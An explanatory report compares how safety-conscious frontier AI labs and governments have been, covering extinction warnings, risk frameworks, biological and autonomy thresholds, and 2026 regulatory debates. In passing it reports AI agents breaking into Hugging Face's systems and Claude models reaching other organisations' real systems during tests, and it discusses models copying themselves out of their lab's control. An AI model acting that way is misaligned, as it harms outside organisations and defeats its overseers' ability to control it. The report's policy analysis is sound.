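# Have frontier AI labs been more safety-conscious than governments?

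## What is being compared and how caution can be judged

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A coalition of experts from universities, think tanks and industry introduced the term "frontier" in a July 2023 white paper, as its co-authors later explained in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They meant highly capable models whose abilities could be dangerous. The dangers include help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Only governments can make rules that bind these companies. Whether the companies or the governments have been more safety-conscious is contested, and the answer depends a good deal on which companies and governments one compares and what one accepts as a sign of caution.

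### The companies and the governments

The comparison mostly covers five companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk. They do not act as a bloc, and xAI is the only major lab that does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. According to a second article in Lawfare, the forum has no statutory authority or government oversight, and membership is voluntary.

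Among governments, the US federal government matters most, since all five companies are American or American-owned. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes federal AI policy since January 2025 as "light touch", with innovation and competitiveness first. Under this approach, the government had by June 2026 issued an executive order that lets labs choose whether to share models with federal evaluators and rules out mandatory licensing. The evaluators include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. "Safety institute" is the general name for a government body that tests advanced AI models.

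The American states are a separate actor. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, says in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* that most US action is in the states, naming New York, California, Illinois, Colorado and Utah. Britain's best-known instrument is its safety institute, AISI, which evaluates frontier models before release. The European Union adopted a general AI Act in 2024, and companies that sell in Europe must comply with it.

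China is the hardest government to assess. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in a Brookings Institution discussion of that summer's international AI summits, write that China aims to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. But Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, left China out of a comparison of six governance arrangements because he could not read the Chinese-language regulatory texts needed to assess it fairly.

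### Where a check can sit

A lab builds a frontier model in stages. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The lab then trains the model further by rewarding it for following instructions, solving problems and operating software. During and after this work, staff and sometimes outsiders test what harmful things the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The lab's engineers may use the model before customers do, and may use it to help build its successor. Finally, the lab releases the model, either through a service it can switch off or as open weights, which are files that anyone can download and the lab cannot take back.

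A check can apply at any of these stages. A lab can delay the start of training, as Anthropic did when it put off pre-training its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Congress could also require a wait at a later stage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He has also suggested giving the government authority to block training or release.

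Most proposals put a check between testing and release, and its effect depends on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI test before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

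A check at release also misses the earlier stages. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before release in Europe. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), citing New York Times reporting, says this left it unclear whether the Act covered a breach in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The claim and its denial

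The strongest case for the labs is that they warned about AI's risks and set rules for themselves before governments did, while governments turned to racing for the lead in AI. Lab leaders said publicly that AI might escape human control. When most governments had no rules for advanced AI, labs published risk frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2025 the United States made global dominance in AI its aim, with lighter regulation as a means.

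The events of 2026 strengthen this case. Anthropic held back its Mythos model and, through Project Glasswing, recruited more than 50 organisations to vet it before any public release. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* calls this the most robust attempt yet at self-governance for frontier models, but notes that the project has no binding authority to block a launch. By July the chiefs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for mandatory audits, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

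Leaders in Washington publicly took the opposite position. President Trump called AI safety risks a "hoax", and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'* (2026) reports that in the same week House Speaker Mike Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules. Companies seldom ask for limits on themselves, but these did so several times in one year. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

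People who deny that labs have been more safety-conscious start from who makes the decisions. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a September article for Brookings, that self-regulation is not enough to ensure that labs decide with the public interest in view. In February of that year he wrote that without rules companies can "act unilaterally in their own interest" (Wheeler's *Governing the AI Transition* draws the lesson from the 1996 telecommunications law). Of the administration's national policy framework he wrote that "Power does not regulate itself", and that without action accountability stays voluntary. In October, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the voluntary accord the labs had just signed at the White House left them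 free to define the scope of their own oversight. He does not want officials to dictate engineering practice. In a 2024 Brookings essay, he and Blair Levin preferred that government oversee safety standards, based on the old common-law principle that a provider must anticipate and mitigate the harm its product may do.

Other critics doubt the labs' motives as well as their method. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), the labs welcome regulation "as long as it's regulation [they have] designed". In July, more than 1,100 lab employees, including Amodei, asked Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that some critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work the industry could stop itself. David Sacks,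 who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is also suspicious of the labs' motives, but he wants fewer rules. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because it would impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb and small developers cannot.

The claim under examination is that labs have been more careful than governments. Wheeler argues that the public should not have to rely on whatever care the labs take voluntarily. Someone could accept both claims, but the two sides disagree about how to interpret the labs' conduct. If a published framework or a call for regulation mainly serves to keep real regulators away, it is weak evidence of caution. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, argues that this has happened before. Around 2018, Meta began self-governance initiatives that, in her view, seemed intended mainly to forestall government scrutiny, and jury trials later revealed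 that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Khan is hardly a neutral witness, since she formerly chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which polices such conduct, but the pattern she describes is the one to test for in the AI labs.

### Six kinds of evidence

In this report, "safety-conscious" means acting to reduce severe risks from AI. Labs and governments are judged by what they do and what they give up to do it, as well as by what they say. Six kinds of evidence are relevant, and each kind of evidence about labs has a counterpart for governments.

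| Evidence | What a lab can show | What a government can show |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Public statements that AI could cause catastrophe | Official statements and summit declarations to the same effect |
| Written promises | A risk framework, or a pledge to stop if safeguards fall short | A strategy, a bill, a signed international declaration |
| Promises kept | Tests and safeguards in place when the promise falls due | Money, staff and enforcement behind the announcement |
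| Independent testing | Real access for outsiders, who may publish what they find | A testing body with skill, access and some influence over release |
| Binding rules | Support for laws that would constrain the lab itself | Laws in force, with penalties |
| Costly restraint | A model withheld, training paused, a contract refused | Growth, speed or military advantage given up |

In this report, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release if those safeguards are inadequate.

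Independent testing deserves its own row because the labs otherwise assess their own systems. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on a company to disclose a dangerous failure. Independent testing is difficult partly because computing power and expertise are concentrated in industry. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of global AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers.

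The row on binding rules is uneven because a government can be faulted for passing no law, while a lab can only support or oppose one. Rost faced a similar problem when he applied one set of questions (about legitimacy, accountability and the power to correct a system, among others) to both AISI and the labs' voluntary commitments. He expected objections to including the commitments, the weakest design in his sample, but kept them because they are the mechanism that governs the most capable systems. He acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgments.

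### Why a costly act tells more than a cheap one

Under the definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back would be impossible or bring it a significant penalty, and the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Many voluntary commitments fall short of this strict definition, since a company can rewrite its own policy and face only some bad press.

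The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied a related idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It describes a costly signal as a pledge or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down. The losses can also be immediate, as when a company cancels a product. Either way, insincere actors have a reason not to send the signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies the idea to AI developers who adopt ethical principles. Such principles are easy to fake and may be useless as signals of how a company will behave. A signal that is easy to fake can still be informative if it is costly to send, provided the cost does not also deter honest developers.

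A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. **All the numbers are invented.** Suppose an observer thinks a lab equally likely to be cautious or careless. Suppose also that 90% of cautious actors and 60% of careless ones would publish a risk framework, whereas 30% of cautious actors and 3% of careless ones would cancel a profitable release. Bayes' rule gives the revised odds:

odds of caution after the act = odds before × (share of cautious actors who do it ÷ share of careless actors who do it)

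| Act | Ratio | Chance the lab is cautious if it acts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Cancels a profitable release | 30 ÷ 3 = 10 | 91% | 42% |

Publication raises the observer's probability that a lab is cautious only from 50% to 60%, while cancellation raises it to 91%. The last column, which is easier to overlook, shows the effect of not taking each step. Publishing nothing counts against a lab, because nearly every cautious lab would have published. Never having cancelled a release counts against it only slightly, because most cautious labs would not have cancelled one either.

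The result depends heavily on the 3%. If the withheld model was also too expensive to run, or likely to bring lawsuits, more careless firms would have withheld it too. If their share were 15%, the ratio would drop to 2 and the observer's estimate to 67%. So judging an act of restraint requires knowing what the firm gave up. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A firm with such large commitments, and perhaps soon with public shareholders, makes a real sacrifice when it pauses.

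Outside pressure also affects the numbers. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear firms set up a body to inspect one another. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) argues that industries regulate themselves less from altruism than from fear of disaster and of harsher government rules. If so, a careless lab may publish a framework because a government might otherwise act, and the government deserves part of the credit. The author, who sits on the nuclear body's advisory board, thinks AI's biggest problem may be that government can no longer credibly threaten to act.

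The same reasoning applies to governments, since a careless government would also sign a summit declaration. CSET's Owen Daniels used the Biden administration's executive order on AI to discuss clear signals from governments (summarised in CSET's *Costly signaling*, 2023). The next administration dropped that approach in January 2025, so a signal from one administration may be weak evidence of how the next will act.

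### Two errors to avoid

The answer depends on which lab is compared with which government. The whole industry looks careful if Anthropic is compared with the Trump White House, while governments look careful if xAI is compared with California. Anthropic does not stand for every lab, and Meta and xAI are missing from the list of companies that VandeHei and Allen credit with appeals for limits on 30 November. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner gave two examples of governments recovering from a bad start: California passed a less controversial AI bill a year after the fight over its predecessor, and the EU finished a code of practice that had looked likely to collapse. Neither governments nor labs are single actors. In April 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety testing, but it was still stalled five months later.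 Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

The other error is to judge caution by names or speeches instead of conduct. The American and British safety institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but that alone does not show whether they test more or fewer models. Trump's officials championed deregulation in public, yet Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed them into improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's. Altman's statements changed within weeks, from advocating a "lighter touch regulatory stance" in October, according to the Los Angeles Times, to asking for shared limits on superintelligence by the end of November.

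## Early warnings of human extinction from companies and states

The case for the labs usually starts with their leaders' early warnings. Sam Altman wrote about human extinction six years before the British government put the risk of uncontrolled general AI into an official strategy. The heads of three labs signed a joint warning in 2023, five months before governments agreed on one at Bletchley Park. But academics had warned before any of them, and the labs went on to build the technology they were warning about.

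### Academics, then Altman, then OpenAI

In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a best-seller. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he argued that true artificial intelligence might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and that careless development could cause human extinction. Few people worked on the problem at the time. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk's $10 million gift for research on such risks was about five times their combined budgets.

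Altman drew on this work in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a blog post he wrote before he co-founded OpenAI, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He described the development of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that programmers usually give such a system something to optimise, and that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. Most goals could make use of resources that people now use, and a machine that continues to exist is better able to reach many of them. So a machine could wipe people out without ill will, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He gave no date for superhuman machine intelligence, because progress might look slow and then "go vertical".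 He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but assume that it was far off.

In December 2015 Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, with themselves as co-chairs, and said they wanted the benefits of digital intelligence to be spread as widely and evenly as possible. Within days, an independent blogger objected in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that wide distribution protects people against a tyrant but makes things worse if the main danger is an accident. The essay imagines a nuclear bomb that is as easy to build as a Model T car and destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. The elites, delighted that no country can monopolise the bomb, post the instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

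By 2018 OpenAI had moved some way towards this view. In its Charter, a statement of principles published that year, OpenAI said it expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

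The Charter does not mention extinction, but unlike Altman's post, it includes a promise that would have required a major sacrifice from OpenAI. The company still kept a lot of discretion, since it would settle the details case by case and decide alone whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help.

### Britain in 2021 and the warnings of 2023

In September 2021, 14 months before the release of ChatGPT, the UK government published its *National AI Strategy*. In a short passage, ministers said they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning a general AI whose aims do not match those of people. The government also undertook to assess long-term AI safety across departments, and to work with defence officials and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

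These were the last two of ten actions on governing AI. The first was to develop a "pro-innovation" position on regulation, and the strategy as a whole aimed to make Britain an AI and science superpower. Ministers, like the labs, were therefore warning about AI while promoting it.

Lab leaders issued their joint warning on 30 May 2023, in a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI. A few politicians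 signed as well, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

The one-sentence statement does not commit its signatories to any action. A letter that Musk and many others had signed two months earlier did propose one, a pause in AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy. An executive who warns the public that his product could end the world also signals to investors that it is very powerful.

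Amodei went further on 25 July, when he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. Privacy, bias and misinformation were already problems. He expected that within two or three years people might be able to misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology. In the longer term, highly autonomous systems without safeguards might threaten "humanity as a whole". He conceded that this last risk might sound like science fiction, and suggested that lawmakers approach it indirectly, by practising on the nearer ones.

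Amodei had some evidence for the biological warning. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply the specialist knowledge that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Models in 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if nobody added safeguards.

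He then asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether a system could escape control. He said such standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. This was a stronger statement than the one-sentence warning, because he was telling lawmakers they might have to slow his own industry.

Governments were more guarded that month. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China told the Council in July 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Britain, which chaired the meeting, published a set of papers on frontier AI in October, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. In one, the Government Office for Science concluded that there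 was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems that people failed to align or control.

At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They traced the risk to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. One reader's comment on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on an online forum, graded the wording a B+ because it did not mention AI takeover or the death of every human being. That is a fair description, though "issues of control" was probably about as close to naming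 those outcomes as a text acceptable to both the United States and China would come.

### Why build what one fears

Amodei opened his testimony by asking why anyone who believes the risks are so severe would develop the technology at all. He gave three reasons. The first was that the benefits, such as treating cancer and lowering the cost of energy, would be profound if people could mitigate the risks. The second was that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand that power to adversaries who do not share American values. The third was that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a lab at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn others.

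OpenAI had similarly argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though it wanted safety to progress faster relative to capability.

The argument depends on somebody building very powerful AI even if the careful labs abstain. The objection is that another well-funded lab makes everybody hurry. A little algebra shows where the two sides part. Suppose that a careless lab will build the technology if the careful one stays out, with a probability *R* of catastrophe. If the careful lab joins, it has a chance *p* of getting there first, and in that case the probability falls to *r*. Its arrival also shortens the time everyone has for safety work, which adds *h* to the risk whoever wins. Joining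 reduces the overall risk only if

*p* × (*R* − *r*) > *h*

With invented figures of 20% for *R*, 10% for *r* and one third for *p*, the left side is 3.3 percentage points. If the extra competition adds four percentage points of risk, the careful lab raises the overall risk by joining, even though it is half as risky as its rival. Amodei would probably reply that a careful lab also lowers *R* because competitors copy its methods, which he called a "race to the top".

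The claim that others would build the technology anyway looks reasonable, since Chinese developers did produce strong models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). But nobody can say how quickly Chinese developers would have moved if American labs had not shown them what was possible.

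The record on racing is worse for the labs. Musk, OpenAI's first co-chair, later founded xAI, and Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders had worried about a race, but the organisation helped to supply two of its own competitors. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had also dropped its promise to step aside for a safer project, which was supposed to limit the damage from a race. Altman had written earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is close to OpenAI's founding idea of 2015, and the parable of the cheap bomb still applies to it.

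The evidence on whether a lab at the frontier makes AI safer is mixed. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a forensic timeline from Hugging Face that counts about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. The value of *r* in the inequality may therefore be higher than the careful labs assumed. However, researchers without access to such models could not have discovered this behaviour, and Anthropic reported its own cases. On speed, the objection has on the whole held up better than the argument. The labs' justification rests largely on the claim that a more careless group would otherwise have led, and whether that is true remains unknown.

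### The Security Council in September 2026

By 2026, lab leaders and the US government had diverged on AI safety. In December 2024 the United States convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI, where Secretary-General António Guterres insisted that people must keep control over decisions about the use of force (United Nations, *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That 'AI' Must Never Equal 'Advancing Inequality'*). Two months later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

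On 23 September 2026, France convened what Stanciuc describes as the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman and Amodei spoke. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Altman: "We could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to "humanity as a whole", the same phrase he had used to senators three years earlier.

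His requests had become more specific, and he now addressed them to all states. He asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification methods and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

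Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, had signed the extinction statement alongside both men. He told the Council that the companies acknowledged catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, he said, but independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he added, rejecting the labs' claim that they are trapped in a race.

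This concerns the weak point in the case for building. Amodei had promised the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. If Anthropic can do that, competition does not force it to keep pace. If it cannot, because a slower lab would soon fall behind the frontier and lose its reason for building, the promise is worth much less. Amodei answered that the problem is too large for any one company or country. That supports common rules, but it does not explain why a lab should keep up its pace until they are in place.

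Governments replied in very different ways. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the labs that states could not rely on companies to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, and he promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response, and gave development and security equal weight.

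Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". He also argued that "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice. This makes some sense because few governments can test a frontier model themselves, but it does not answer the labs' point that the danger crosses borders. A day earlier, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but he added that the United States would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports.

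### How much credit the early warnings deserve

The labs were less far ahead of governments than the dates suggest. Altman was not running an AI company when he wrote his post, so it is evidence only of his own beliefs. OpenAI's Charter came three years before the British strategy, but its warning was about a race without time for precautions. Britain had named the risk of non-aligned AGI 20 months before the lab chiefs signed their joint statement. British governments of both main parties have since held roughly the same view, whereas the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under one president and turned against international rules under the next.

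Lab leaders also knew more than officials about their models. Amodei knew what his models could contribute to biological misuse because his company had built and tested them, and he told senators that officials he had briefed found the results disquieting. He deserves credit for disclosing this, but less for doing so before governments did, since officials could hardly have raised an alarm about findings they had not seen.

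Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, so the list of signatories is some evidence of how the labs differ. But it mainly separates people who believed in the danger from people who did not, or who did not care to say so. It is doubtful that a company deserves credit for believing in the danger if it goes on building. An executive who thinks his product might kill everyone and sells it anyway has to meet a higher standard of care than one who sincerely thinks it harmless.

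So the order of the warnings supports only the narrow claim that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took the risk of extinction seriously in public before the US federal government did. It provides no evidence in favour of Meta and little against Britain.

The warnings of 2026 are somewhat better evidence than the early ones, because Altman and Amodei were by then contradicting President Trump, whose government buys from their industry and can regulate it. Critics who see their appeals as attempted regulatory capture would say that they stood to gain from the rules they requested. Altman also does not appear to have suffered much for disagreeing with Trump. He was among the technology executives who dined with Trump and Xi Jinping at the White House after the two presidents' talks on 24 September, the day after the briefing.

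## Company risk frameworks and the governments that asked for them

Anthropic published the first risk framework within four months of the one-sentence warning of May 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required them to, and defenders of the labs cite the frameworks as proof that companies acted before governments did. That is true of Anthropic, with some qualifications, but mostly untrue of the other two, because governments had by then asked companies for safety policies. Companies published most of the existing frameworks after governments had obtained a promise to do so and set a deadline.

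### One biological threshold, step by step

A framework is a series of conditional promises. The lab names a threat and sets a capability threshold for it. It tests its models for signs that they are nearing the threshold, prepares safeguards, and then decides whether it may continue training a model or release it. Biological weapons are a good example because nearly every framework covers them and Anthropic worked on them first.

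Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. For biology, the company planned to work with experts to determine who might attempt an attack, with what aims and methods, and how likely each case was. It expected AI to help non-state attackers first, presumably because states already have scientists.

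Anthropic modeled its threshold on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. At AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the dangerous information a model gives is either no better than a search engine's or too unreliable to use. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

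Two details made this threshold stricter than it looks. Anthropic did not count a model's refusals of dangerous requests, because a thief could cheaply undo the training behind them. It counted anything the model could do after further training that cost less than 1% of the original. Anthropic also left other companies' language models out of the comparison, so a lab could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

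The threshold was also vague. Anthropic did not say how much of an increase was "substantial", had not yet published its biology tests, and acknowledged that people disagreed about the threat models. It was more precise about the other ability that would put a model at ASL-3, early signs that the model could copy itself and keep running without human help. For that ability, it listed five sample tasks, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and set the warning line at half the tasks. Later versions made the biological threshold more concrete. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes version 2.2, which concerns models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was still called ARC Evals in 2023.

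A lab that waits until the end of training to test a model may find that it has already built a dangerous one. Anthropic promised to test every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improvements in training methods. The company designed its tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer.

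Together, the two numbers are meant to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. If the dangerous ability would appear at 60 units of effective compute, the tests give a warning from 10 units. In the worst case, the lab tests a model at 9.9 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 39.6, when it gets the warning with the model still about a third short of the danger. This assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do, so a test might miss an ability the model already has.

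Anthropic planned two sets of safeguards for ASL-3. The first set was against theft and had to be ready before the company trained an ASL-3 model. Criminals and terrorists should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model, and theft should be significantly expensive even for a state. The second set covered how the model was used. Before release, leading experts would have to try and fail to get the model's help with a mass-casualty attack, spending at least many dozens of hours on each subject. The company might also run experiments comparing how well similar groups did with and without the model. After release, automated systems would look for misuse, and Anthropic would keep records for at least 30 days. Some vetted users, such as cancer researchers, might get fuller access than the public.

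The last step is deciding how to respond to the test results. Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready. If the test proved too sensitive, the company could write a better one and resume training. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock it down, and senior executives would consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

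This pause commitment was the most demanding part of the policy, but only Anthropic could enforce it. The company would write the tests, run them and decide whether they had been too strict. Its board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting a trust that Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, but only in consultation with governments.

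The biological threshold eventually had consequences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review whose advisory panel draws on 30 countries, records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody make biological weapons. About two years earlier, Amodei had told senators to expect such a risk in two to three years. The tests did not establish that the models were dangerous, but the frameworks were meant to make labs act on that kind of doubt.

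### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did differently

The first versions of the three frameworks had the same steps but differed in where they set the thresholds, what the company would give up and who would decide.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines and textbooks | "High": a person with basic training could create a threat, or an expert a new kind | Two levels: significant help for a non-expert with known threats, or for an expert with new ones |
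| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever needed, including after a rise of more than twofold | Aim of every sixfold rise, and every three months of further training |
| If safeguards are late | Pause training | Withhold release at "High", stop development at "Critical" | Put the model on hold, or add further protocols |
| Who decides | The company, with board approval for changes to the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, and the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |

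OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI planned to score every model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

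If a model could help someone with one introductory biology course make a biological weapon, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks required the company to tighten its security. Only Anthropic promised to stop training if the security measures were late. OpenAI could keep training and withhold the model from release until its safeguards lowered the risk score to medium. It had to stop training only at the critical level, which for biology meant a model that could help anyone make a known weapon, or help an expert create a new agent as dangerous as the worst existing ones.

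The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad that the framework existed and thought it better than expected, but called it vague and thought the critical thresholds too high. The autonomy thresholds support the second objection, since one sign of critical risk was that a model could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the company's security. A lab that stops only at that point must recognise the ability before the model uses it. To address this, OpenAI planned to forecast risks and have safeguards ready by the time a model reached that level, which works only if the forecasts are good.

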